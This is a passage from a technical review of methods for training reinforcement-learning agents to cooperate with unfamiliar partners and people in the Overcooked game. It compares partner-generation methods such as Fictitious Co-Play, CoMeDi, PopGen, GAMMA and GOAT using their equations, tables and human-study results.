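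In these kitchens, the larger gain came from practice with partners who play badly. This complicates the usual explanation of why the method works, since the lever game suggests that the main danger is meeting an unfamiliar convention. Conventions may still matter, because if both walking directions were equally likely, even four runs would include both seven times out of eight.

The scores with untrained and self-play partners are less impressive than they look, because the cooperator had trained with agents of the same kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticise this way of testing in *ZSC-Eval* and doubt that human proxies behave enough like people. The human proxy is the fairest of the three tests, but only a study with people can show whether the agent works with them.

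### The study with 114 people

For that study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, with agents from different training methods in random order. After every second game, participants rated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned 10 cents for each dish served, and the average bonus was $6.74, or between three and four dishes per game. Because the payment rewarded the same outcome as the agents' training, the study tested coordination on a shared goal.

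Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with agents trained by self-play, population play, or behavioural cloning play, in which an agent trains with a model of a person. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). In each kitchen, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least as well as the others. The version without past checkpoints again did much worse.

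People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent overall, but the evidence is less consistent. It was strong for the comparison with self-play (p < 0.001), weaker for population play (p = 0.011), and barely significant for behavioural cloning play (p = 0.047). The last result would not be significant after a simple correction for the four comparisons made with this agent, which would require p below 0.0125. In the Asymmetric and Forced layouts, participants sometimes preferred other agents.

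People preferred behavioural cloning play to population play (p = 0.003), although their teams delivered about the same number of soups with each, so the score alone does not explain their preferences.

To find out why the scores differed, Strouse and colleagues looked at how the players moved. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35% of steps, more than any other agent, and ranked first in every kitchen except Forced. They took this as a sign that it collided less often. It probably wasn't just wandering about, since it also made more deliveries. People stood still much of the time, and self-play and population-play agents had rarely trained with partners who did that. Training with untrained and half-trained partners may have prepared the Fictitious Co-Play agent for this.

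In kitchens with two pots, the agent also used the two pots more evenly than the other agents did. The pot it used most accounted for about 55.5% of its use, compared with about 57% for people. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, the same habit that left Carroll and colleagues' self-play agent waiting beside the wrong pot.

The participants' comments are consistent with this, although it is unclear which agents they describe. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know they had to move around other players, while others got stuck until the participant stepped aside. The same person liked it when a partner chose one role and left them the other. Another, who was slower at moving around the kitchen, preferred partners that accepted tomatoes and plates instead of working on their own.

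### The case for doing without human data

Carroll and colleagues had concluded from a study with 60 people that agents need to train with a model of human behaviour. Their agent trained with such a model did better than those trained through self-play or in a small population. They thought it unlikely that the model helped only because it acted more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposed the agent to more situations. But they said that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

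The Fictitious Co-Play results are strong evidence that varied partners can be enough. None of the agent's 96 training partners had learned from a person, yet it did better than the agent trained with a human model, both when paired with people and when paired with the human proxy. The proxy result is especially striking because the other agent had trained with a model built in the same way as the proxy. All the agents used the same learning algorithm and network design, so the training partners are the obvious explanation for the difference. The method also avoids the cost and possible privacy problems of recording people.

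This comparison should be treated cautiously because behavioural cloning play trained with a single model of a person, and that model was built from less data than Carroll and colleagues had used (12,000 steps per kitchen instead of 18,000). The result shows that training with a varied pool of partners works better than training with one rough model of a person, but it does not show that it would work better than training with a varied pool of good models of people. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

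Human data also slightly influenced the design of Fictitious Co-Play. Strouse and colleagues chose a population of 32 after comparing scores with the human proxy, which they had built from human games. The choice probably made little difference, since 16 runs gave almost the same score, but someone without human data for a new game would need another way to choose the population size.

### What the seeds leave out

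Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that they had to decide by hand how to vary the partners and which checkpoints to keep, which takes time and lets their assumptions shape the pool. They also warn that harder games might need an unrealistically large population. For example, if self-play finds a convention in only one run out of a hundred, a pool of 32 runs would miss it 72% of the time, and the designers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of including it.

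More runs would not add strategies that self-play never settles on. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen that accepts several kinds of soup. Onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so every partner in the Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup, though different seeds produced different ways of making it. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with these partners added onions and made the soup worthless.

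The method also needs a known, fixed reward, and Strouse and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee agreement with human values. They tested it in only one game. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that this game is a poor test because most failures in it come from unfamiliar situations, not difficult coordination. That would help explain why training with bad partners helped so much.

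Fictitious Co-Play has become a standard baseline, including in later studies with human players such as *PECAN* (2023) and *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025). Several papers report newer methods that beat it. Teiletche and colleagues paired a Fictitious Co-Play agent with four scripted cooks, each with its own style, and it scored zero with the worst of them in all five training runs. It put almost no onions in the pots and mostly collected and served soup, so a partner that also left the pots empty would have given it nothing to serve. Their own agent averaged 31.2 points with its worst partner, but its results varied widely between runs.

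*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a study with 73 participants in which its agent outscored Fictitious Co-Play in the Ring and Circuit kitchens. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained in both kitchens, and the new agent in neither. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the game, so training in varied kitchens may not fully explain its higher scores. Its training partners were still produced as in Fictitious Co-Play, using six self-play agents with different seeds, each saved early, midway and late in training.

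## How to generate partners that differ in ways that matter

Fictitious Co-Play relies on random seeds to make its partners play differently. Teiletche and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. They trained five groups of four self-play agents with different seeds and noted which landmark each agent used most. A group covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, about the same as the 2.7 expected if each agent's landmark were picked at random. In one group, all four agents chose the same landmark.

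Designers can instead reward partners for being different, but then they must decide which differences count. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which two pairs of cooks divide the work in the same way and differ only in the routes they walk. If the pairs swap a cook, both new pairs score as well as before. A measure that compares movements would count these as two strategies, although a cooperator that had learned from one would learn little from the other.

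### Different actions, different games

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward partners for taking unusual actions. In each state s, they average the policies of the n partners:

π̄(a|s) = (1/n) × [π₁(a|s) + π₂(a|s) + … + πₙ(a|s)]

This is the chance that a partner picked at random from the population takes action a. Each partner then trains in self-play on the reward

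R(s, a) − η log π̄(a|s)

where R is the game's ordinary reward and η sets the size of the bonus. An action that the population takes 90% of the time adds 0.11η, and one that it takes 10% of the time adds 2.3η. The average bonus in a state is the entropy of π̄, which measures how unpredictable the population's next action is. Zhao and colleagues call it the population entropy.

Partners can earn this bonus by acting randomly instead of differing from each other. Suppose two cooks are at a junction. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, the population entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. It is also 0.69 if each cook tosses a coin to decide. Teiletche and colleagues point out that population entropy is the sum of the partners' average individual randomness and the disagreement between them, and that training can raise it by increasing either.

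Some measurements by Zhao and colleagues suggest that randomness played a large part when the bonus was big. At their two highest settings of η, the population entropy in the Circuit kitchen was 1.791. Choosing evenly among Overcooked's six actions gives 1.792, so the average policy was almost completely random. Five partners that never acted randomly could not have exceeded log 5, or 1.61. Randomness does not add a strategy, but some may still be useful, since untrained partners were part of the successful mix in Fictitious Co-Play.

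Zhao and colleagues also changed how often the cooperator meets each partner. They rank the partners from 1 (the highest return with the cooperator) to n (the lowest), and choose partner i with probability

P(i) = rankᵢᵏ / (rank₁ᵏ + rank₂ᵏ + … + rankₙᵏ)

With k = 0, all partners get the same share of the games, and as k grows, training concentrates on the hardest partner. With five partners and k = 1, the easiest gets 7% of the games and the hardest 33%. The method chooses partners much as AlphaStar chose opponents. The population included beginner checkpoints, as in Fictitious Co-Play, so much of the extra practice may have gone to partners that were merely incompetent.

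Zhao and colleagues prove that this sampling protects the agent's score with a person if some partner in the population behaves closely enough like that person. The proof assumes that such a partner exists, and ensuring this is the hard part.

In tests with a human proxy, Zhao and colleagues' cooperator scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in all five standard kitchens, and it did best when trained with both the entropy bonus and the rank-based sampling. It also had the highest average score with people recruited online, about the same as pairs of people playing together. Fictitious Co-Play used ten self-play runs in these tests, twice the five in Zhao and colleagues' population but well below the 32 that Strouse and colleagues had settled on.

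Trajectory Diversity compares whole games instead of single actions. *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) gives a population a bonus that is large when the record of a game (its trajectory) reveals which policy played it. The bonus is a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. Lupu, Hu and Foerster warn that one odd action in a long game could be enough to earn the bonus, and they include a setting that makes the comparison more local to reduce this problem.

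Lupu and colleagues tested the bonus in a game where one player picks a row and the other a column of a ten-by-ten table. Eight rows each give a reward of 1 with a column of their own and almost nothing elsewhere, much like the levers. The first column gives 1 with either of the first two rows. The researchers trained 50 populations of two partners with the bonus, along with a best response to each population, and then paired the best responses with each other. These reliably chose the first column and one of the first two rows, so they always matched. Best responses to populations trained without the bonus did only slightly better than chance, and no better than agents trained alone.

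The bonus works here because it pushes the two partners towards different rows, while the best response has to suit both, and only the first two rows allow this. The method therefore succeeded by finding two partners whose difference had no effect on the score, which in this game happened to lead to the safest choice. In a kitchen with many routes to the same pot, the same bonus could fill a population with partners that share one strategy and differ only in the route they take.

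In a longer paper of the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) report better cross-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The gain was modest. Best responses to a pool with the bonus scored 24.09 in cross-play, compared with 23.66 without it (*TrajeDi AAMAS poster*, 2021).

### Partners that do badly together

Sarkar and colleagues use the game's reward to decide whether a difference between partners matters. If a new partner scores well with an existing one, it adds little. If it scores well with a copy of itself but badly with all the existing partners, it probably follows a new convention.

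In one test game, two players each make a series of left or right moves without seeing the other's. Many conventions earn a reward S, and these are all compatible with each other. Only one convention earns a different reward, G, and it is incompatible with the rest. Methods that reward different actions usually find several S conventions and miss G. Another method rewards the second partner with its self-play return minus its return with the first. If the first partner already earns S, another S convention scores S − S = 0, while the G convention scores G − 0 = G. In the experiment, the second partner consistently learned G.

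LIPO, by Charakorn and colleagues, applies this idea to a whole population at once. It raises each partner's return with itself and lowers the partners' returns with each other. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* notes that training all partners at the same time can be unstable. CoMeDi, by Sarkar and colleagues, adds one partner at a time and freezes the earlier ones.

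Maximising incompatibility can still leave some partner strategies out of the population. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives a counterexample in which agents walk to the corners of a grid. A population with one partner for each of the four corners scores 36 − 48α on LIPO's objective, where α is the weight on cross-play. A population with two partners for one corner and two for another scores 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. LIPO's objective therefore favours the population with duplicates, and a cooperator trained with that population gets no practice with partners that head for the other two corners.

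### Partners that sabotage strangers

A partner trained to do badly with others can also learn to sabotage the game deliberately. In the ten-round lever game, suppose partner A opens with lever 4 and then pulls lever 7 in every round, while partner B opens with lever 5 and then also pulls lever 7. They match in nine rounds, so together they score 9. If A instead avoids lever 7 whenever its partner doesn't open with lever 4, their score falls to 0, while A still scores 10 with its own copy. By the incompatibility measure, A and B are now completely different, although nothing useful about their play has changed.

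Sarkar and colleagues call such a password a handshake. In one of their Overcooked examples, a cook puts a plate in an odd place, where a copy of the same policy would pick it up. If the plate stays there, the cook detects that its partner is a different policy and sabotages the game. A cooperator trained with such partners would learn passwords that no person uses.

CoMeDi counters this with what Sarkar and colleagues call mixed play. Each of these training games has two parts:

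1. Up to a randomly chosen step, the actions of both players come from a random mixture of self-play and play with a stranger. Rewards in this part do not count.
2. From that step on, the policy plays with its own copy, and the rewards do count.

The switch comes without notice. A misplaced plate might therefore mean that the partner is a stranger, or that the policy is about to earn points with its copy. Wrecking the game at that moment would cost it those points. The full objective for a new partner π is to maximise

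J(π, π) − αJ(π, π*) + βJ_M(π, π*)

where π* is the earlier partner with which π does best, J_M is the return from mixed play, and α and β are weights.

Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game on a line of five positions. At each step both players must move, and they score by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first partner they trained behaved much like a hand-written agent that favours the right, so a useful second partner would get on with one that favours the left. The second partner's results were:

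| Weight on mixed play (β) | Score with its own copy | Score with the first partner | Games with the first partner in which a player steps off the line | Score with the left-favouring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The pair looked most diverse without mixed play, partly because some games ended in a deliberate fall. A weight of 0.5 removed the sabotage and gave the best partner. At a weight of 1, the policy overcorrected and had a perfect game with the first partner 24% of the time. The left-favouring agent made it easy to see which setting was best, but designers would rarely have such a check in a new game.

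For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions and trained a cooperator to imitate all of them while also playing well with a copy of itself. They tested it in the Ring kitchen with 25 people. Teams with this CoMeDi agent served 3.68 dishes on average, compared with 2.48 for the same method without mixed play, 2.24 for a method that rewards different actions, and 2.08 for self-play. Teams with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. Adding mixed play raised the average by 1.2 dishes, which is the most informative result because the two agents differed only in that respect. The study did not include Fictitious Co-Play.

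Sarkar and colleagues also looked at which conventions the participants followed. Of the 5,000 moments they examined, 2,349 clearly fitted one of the eight. Half of these fitted the first convention, which is ordinary self-play, and most of the rest fitted two others. Three conventions hardly ever came up. The search for incompatible partners therefore produced some conventions that people use and others that may have been wasted practice.

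### Play styles described in words

PopGen, by Teiletche and colleagues, begins with descriptions of behaviour. Given an account of the game, a language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) proposes many styles of play, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and selects the best. To measure how varied the styles are, the researchers convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and average the distances between the lists. By this measure, a cook and a waiter should differ more than two players who take different routes to the same pot.

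The model then writes each style as a short Python program. The program plays several trial games, and a model that can interpret images judges whether the play fits the description. If too few games fit, another model suggests corrections and the first one tries again. On average, 66% of trial games fitted their descriptions. When the language model instead wrote a reward function and reinforcement learning produced the partner, the figure was 43%. Cooperators trained with these partners also scored lower than those trained with the Python programs.

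Teiletche and colleagues trained cooperators with four PopGen partners each, using Zhao and colleagues' rank-based sampling. They compared them with cooperators trained on four other kinds of population, in four environments:

- Rendezvous, the game of meeting at one of four landmarks.
- Foraging, where some food is too heavy for one agent to collect alone.
- Hunting, where an agent can catch rabbits alone but needs help to catch a stag, which is worth more.
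- Overcooked, in a large kitchen.

In each environment, they wrote four test partners by hand and did not show them to the language models. The table gives each cooperator's average reward over five runs with whichever test partner it did worst with. For Overcooked, it also gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Training population | Rendezvous | Foraging | Hunting | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
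| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| Maximum Entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Self-play | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

PopGen is ahead in every environment, but its lead over CoMeDi in Rendezvous is negligible. In Overcooked, rewards cannot fall below zero and the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some of the five runs probably still failed almost completely with one partner.

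The average over all four Overcooked partners also makes PopGen look better than it is. PopGen averages 121 and CoMeDi 86, largely because of one cook that fills and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen's cooperator scored 341 with this partner and CoMeDi's scored 81. With the two cooks that mainly serve, CoMeDi's cooperator scored 141 and 112, while PopGen's scored 53 with each. Without the cook that never serves, CoMeDi averages 88 and PopGen 47.

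A separate experiment gives better support for variety itself. Teiletche and colleagues kept the pool at eight partners and changed how many of them were distinct, filling the remaining places with copies. With one or two distinct styles, every cooperator failed with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst-case reward rose sharply, to as much as 39 on average. The pool size and training budget stayed the same, so the extra styles probably caused the improvement.

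All the test partners were scripted, and Teiletche and colleagues say that only a study with people can show whether the method helps human players. The test may also favor PopGen, because a hand-written cook that "only fetches onions and loads the pot" is the sort of partner PopGen produces. The Fictitious Co-Play pool came from only four self-play runs instead of 32.

### Partners that can change their ways

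However they are generated, the partners in these pools mostly keep to one way of playing. A cooperator that trains with them learns to follow, and two followers can get stuck, like the copiers in the lever game. Even when following works, the cooperator may adopt a partner's poor convention when the partner would have adapted to a better one.

Suppose a cooperator and its partner play a 20-round game with two levers. They earn 1 for matching on the good lever and 0.5 for matching on the poor one, and the partner opens with the poor one. If the cooperator follows from the second round, they earn 0.5 × 19 = 9.5 in the remaining rounds. If it instead tries the good lever once, they earn nothing in that round. They then earn 18 over the last 18 rounds if the partner switches, or 9 if the partner doesn't and the cooperator goes back to the poor lever. Trying is better on average if the chance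 of a switch is above 1 in 18. In a population of frozen partners with one convention each, that chance is zero, so the cooperator learns never to try.

ConventionPlay, by Sriraman and colleagues, adds partners that can switch between some conventions but not all. It starts with a population of self-play agents and calculates their cross-play matrix. Agents that do well and badly with the same partners have similar rows, so the method groups them as followers of one convention. It then trains each adaptive partner with agents from at least two groups, but never all of them. Finally, it trains the cooperator with the fixed and adaptive partners together. Because the cooperator cannot see which conventions a partner can follow, it has to try a better one and watch how the partner responds.

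Grouping partners by convention is useful by itself when random seeds have produced many partners with one convention and few with another. Sriraman and colleagues tested a cooperator that played with partners from each convention equally often, regardless of how many agents followed it. In a deliberately lopsided population, this raised the cooperator's return by up to 40%.

They compared ConventionPlay with earlier methods in three games: a 20-round matching game, a version of Rendezvous with six landmarks, and the workshop in which two agents settle on a way to build an object. The scores below are on a normalised scale, for versions in which every convention has a different value:

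| Game | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptive partners | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 37 | 37 | 24 | 53 |
| Rendezvous | 56 | 61 | 54 | 66 |
| Workshop | 39 | 45 | 14 | 54 |

ConventionPlay scored highest in each of these games when partners could adapt. CoMeDi came closest in the matching game, with 48. ConventionPlay's advantage depends on some conventions being better than others. When all ways of building the object earned the same reward, Fictitious Co-Play and ConventionPlay both scored 83 with adaptive partners.

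Testing a partner wastes time if the partner will not switch conventions. In the matching game, most methods accepted a stubborn partner's worst convention within three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues report a loss of 0–5% with fixed partners. The loss was larger in the workshop when only some conventions differed in value, where ConventionPlay scored 74 and the best earlier method scored 81. All of their test partners were simulated, and the better convention was always the one with the higher shared reward. A person who likes their own routine might not welcome a partner that keeps trying to change it.

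*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains its cooperator only with partners that adapt. It uses a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each of which needs one ingredient from each cook, so the two must settle on the same recipe without talking. Learning agents first train with several hand-written cooks, each of which always makes one recipe, and become followers. The method then freezes these followers and trains the final cooperator with them.

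Each level learned to complement the one below. The followers waited for the hand-written cook to show its choice and committed after it in 85.5% of games. The final cooperator, whose partners all waited for it, committed first in 79.6% of games. Agents trained by earlier methods committed first in only 23% to 46% of games with the same kind of partner, and those pairs often deadlocked.

With adaptive partners not seen in training, the NestRL agent completed the dish in 82% of games, compared with 63% for an agent of the same design trained only with the hand-written cooks. Biswas and colleagues also gave five rival designs the same nested training. All five improved, and three did better than NestRL's own design, the best at 92%. The choice of training partners therefore seems to have mattered more than the network design.

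When partners could make only some of the recipes, the NestRL agent sometimes picked up one ingredient and held it to see how the other cook would react. Its overall success rate was 77%, but probing was not very effective when the agent's first guess was wrong. In those games, the agent switched to a recipe the partner could make 61% of the time, and only 21% of the games where it switched succeeded.

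Freezing the lower level also prevents the private signals that develop when agents learn together. Agents that trained at the same time as their partners succeeded in every game with those partners but in fewer than one in five with others, and some pairs failed even though both agents had settled on the same recipe. Biswas and colleagues prove that nested training cannot produce such signals, provided that the hand-written cooks use none and that one policy can do well with every partner at the level below. Suitable cooks can be written by hand for a game this small, but in a larger game the designers would first need another way to find the basic strategies.

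Biswas and colleagues then tested the agent with 25 people, who also played with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. Teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the NestRL agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). NestRL's success rate rose over the five games of a round while PACE's stayed flat, and participants rated the NestRL agent as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it. This is a small study of one game, but it suggests that training with partners that adapt helps prepare an agent to play with people, who also adapt. The followers in training had learned to adapt from scripted cooks, and Biswas and colleagues plan to widen their range with partners modelled on people.

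## The view that partners must be modelled on people

A pool of partners can be varied and still contain no partner that plays like a person. Overcooked has six actions, so a cook that distinguishes only 100 situations and has one fixed action for each has 6¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁷⁸. People use a tiny fraction of these. Supporters of human models argue that a search for variety can easily miss that fraction and fill the pool with conventions no person would follow. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, add that separate agents cannot cover a complicated task, because each strategy needs its own agent.

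Carroll and colleagues explain why modelling partners on people matters more in cooperation than in competition. If one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent can only do better when the opponent makes a mistake. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the person chose badly. In a common-payoff game, the agent tries for an outcome worth 8 points, which requires the right move from its partner. When the person makes a different move, both get 1.

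### Cloning a cook from sixteen games

To build a model of a person, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked online. They kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They discarded games that ended early or in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone, so the model learned from fairly competent pairs.

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded moment as a prediction problem. The network receives a description of the situation s and adjusts its policy π to maximise

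log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + …

where aₜ is what the person did in situation sₜ. With so few games, Carroll and colleagues described each situation by 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the positions of the other cook and the nearest onion. The clones still got stuck sometimes, for example by walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made them act randomly after three steps in the same place.

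Carroll and colleagues split the games in half and made a clone from each half. One clone became the training partner and the other the human proxy for testing. The cooperator learned to maximise J(π, clone), treating the clone's choices as part of the environment. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often let it do all the work, so in four of the five kitchens training began in self-play and moved gradually to the clone.

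Agents trained by self-play or in a population scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match a clone trained without reinforcement learning, while the agent trained with a clone as its partner did clearly better. The proxy's mistakes explain only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the proxy scored much higher with it.

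In the study with 60 people, each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it beat the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which the proxy could not do.

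Two details weaken this result. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, some incomplete and many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The population also had only three agents, so the study is weak evidence about large, varied pools like the one used to train Fictitious Co-Play, which later outperformed a clone-trained agent.

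### Partners with hidden preferences

A designer can also make partners more like people without recording human play. Yu, Gao and colleagues argue in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* that the usual pools of training partners leave out people's preferences. Every partner in these pools has learned to maximise the game's score, with varying skill, whereas a person may have preferences unrelated to the score, such as a dislike of onions.

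Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each simulated partner a private reward for events in the game:

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

Here φᵢ indicates whether event i has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that event adds to or subtracts from the partner's reward. The method draws the weights at random, trains the partner on R_w alongside a companion that learns from the game's ordinary reward, and keeps only the partner. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the method also discards partners whose games contain nearly the same events as another's. In the main experiments, half of the 36 partners came from this process and half from Zhao and colleagues' maximum-entropy method.

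The cooperator then trains with the whole pool to maximise the game's ordinary reward, not its partner's hidden one. It learns to add tomatoes to a partner's half-finished tomato soup because the finished soup earns points. It has no reason to help with preferences that earn no points. If a partner likes to cover the counters with dishes, the cooperator will learn to work around them.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy, some hidden reward makes that policy a best response. The proof covers people with rigid habits but not people who adapt. In practice, the designers' list of events also limits which preferences the partners can have.

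When a scripted cook kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the new cooperator scored 278, while cooperators trained by Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy and trajectory diversity scored between 16 and 23. This was the most favourable case, but the method also had the highest average score in eight of the ten pairings of a kitchen with a scripted cook. It gained little with cloned human proxies. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the proxies, whose games covered only a narrow part of what people did.

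They also recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how helpful they were, clearly preferring the new one. Then they tried to score as highly as possible. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, teams with the new agent averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the other three. In the kitchen where tomatoes were far away, only the new agent ever added a tomato to a person's unfinished tomato soup, on average 1.4 times per game. With people who preferred onions, it scored about the same as the others. In the two simpler onion-only kitchens, all the agents did about equally well, so the advantage appeared mainly where people had more ways to play.

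### Learning a space of playing styles

A single clone has trouble representing people who play differently from one another. Suppose half the recorded cooks in the Ring kitchen walk clockwise and half anticlockwise. A clone that acts only on the current situation may pick a direction at random each time it stops, which none of those people did.

Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder reads a whole game τ and turns it into a short list of numbers, z, which stands for the player's style. The decoder receives z and the game so far, and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

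E[log p(a₁|z, h₁) + log p(a₂|z, h₂) + …] − β × KL(q(z|τ) ‖ N(0, I))

where hₜ is the history before action aₜ and q(z|τ) is the encoder's distribution over styles. The first part rewards accurate predictions. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard bell curve, with β setting the size of the penalty. This keeps the styles close together, so that a z drawn at random usually decodes into a usable player, often one between two styles in the data.

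GAMMA draws a new z at the start of each training game, and the decoder plays the corresponding partner throughout. The cooperator learns by reinforcement learning to maximise its average return with these partners. The recorded games can come from people, simulated agents or both.

Liang and colleagues also use a small number of human games to guide the choice of partners. They encode the games, average their styles to get z̄, and draw new partners from a bell curve centred on z̄ instead of zero. They fine-tune the autoencoder on the same games. They assume 20 to 50 games are available, which is too few to train the whole model well but enough to indicate where people's styles lie.

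They tested nine agents with 80 people recruited online, in one-minute games in the Circuit kitchen and a harder version where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. In the harder kitchen, an agent trained directly with maximum-entropy partners scored 64, while one trained with a generative model of the same partners scored 88. Neither used human data, so this gain came from using the simulated partners better.

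The version steered by human games scored highest in both kitchens, beating the strongest earlier method by 60% in Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen. There, the strongest earlier method was the agent trained with a simple clone, which had outscored every agent trained directly with a simulated population. This is good evidence that human data can help where there are more ways to play. However, a generative model trained only on human games improved on the simple clone in just one of the two kitchens, and the best results needed both human and simulated data.

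The generative model also reproduces gaps in its training data. No cook in the CoMeDi population used tomatoes, and a cooperator trained with a generative model of that population never learned to use them. Sampling styles between those of the existing cooks could not produce a cook that used tomatoes.

### Searching for partners that expose a weakness

GAMMA draws partners at random, so it spends many games on partners the cooperator already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add a second learning agent, the adversary, which chooses z. Their method is called GOAT. The adversary earns more when the cooperator C has higher regret with the partner P:

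Regret(P, C) = J(P, P) − J(P, C)

This is the score the partner gets with its own copy minus the score it gets with the cooperator. A high value means that the partner can play well but the cooperator has not learned to play with it. Three imaginary partners show why GOAT does not simply look for the lowest score:

| Partner | Score with its own copy | Score with the cooperator | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
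| Stands in a corner | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Makes onion soup | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Makes tomato soup | 80 | 30 | 50 |

An adversary that minimised the score would choose the cook in the corner, whereas one that maximised regret would choose the tomato cook, from whom the cooperator has more to learn. Chaudhary and colleagues saw this difference in their experiments. The score-minimising adversary mostly stayed in one region of the style space, where one of the partners stood still in a corner. GOAT's regret-maximising adversary moved to new regions during training, presumably as the cooperator improved.

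Earlier methods for generating incompatible partners also trained them on self-play return minus cross-play return, which led the partners to sabotage strangers. This could happen because training changed the partner's own network. GOAT freezes the decoder, so the adversary can choose z but cannot change the decoder, which was trained only on games in which both players were trying to cooperate. A penalty and fixed limits also keep the adversary from choosing values of z far from those used in training.

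Freezing therefore keeps partners close to the decoder's data, so they resemble people only as much as that data does. In the Overcooked experiments, the data came from simulated maximum-entropy partners, not people. The example of the cook in the corner shows that a frozen model can still produce useless partners, so the regret measure is needed to avoid them.

Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 people each play six games with six different agents. In the harder soup kitchen, teams with GOAT scored 38% more than teams with the unsteered GAMMA agent, the best earlier method in the comparison. In Circuit, GOAT's scores did not differ significantly from those of GAMMA (p = 0.349) or of an agent trained directly with maximum-entropy partners (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were near the best possible score. That is hard to reconcile with the 60% gain over the strongest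 earlier method that Liang and colleagues reported in the same kitchen, although the implementations may have differed.

The statistics also look doubtful. One comparison has a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which 40 people playing one game with each agent could hardly produce. The test may have counted many measurements from the same game as independent. The reported gain in the harder kitchen is large, but confirming it would take a better analysis or a repeat of the study.

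It is also unclear whether regret is generally the best guide for choosing training conditions. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) tested two methods that select what an agent practises, and both did better with a human proxy in all five test kitchens when they used plain return instead of regret. Those tests did not use GOAT's frozen partner model, so they do not directly contradict GOAT's result.

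GOAT's success gives only limited support to the view that partners must resemble people. It beat the clone-trained agent in both kitchens, although its generative model was trained without any human games. The study did not compare GOAT with GAMMA steered by human data, so it does not show whether a clever search can replace recordings of people.

### How much data imitation needs

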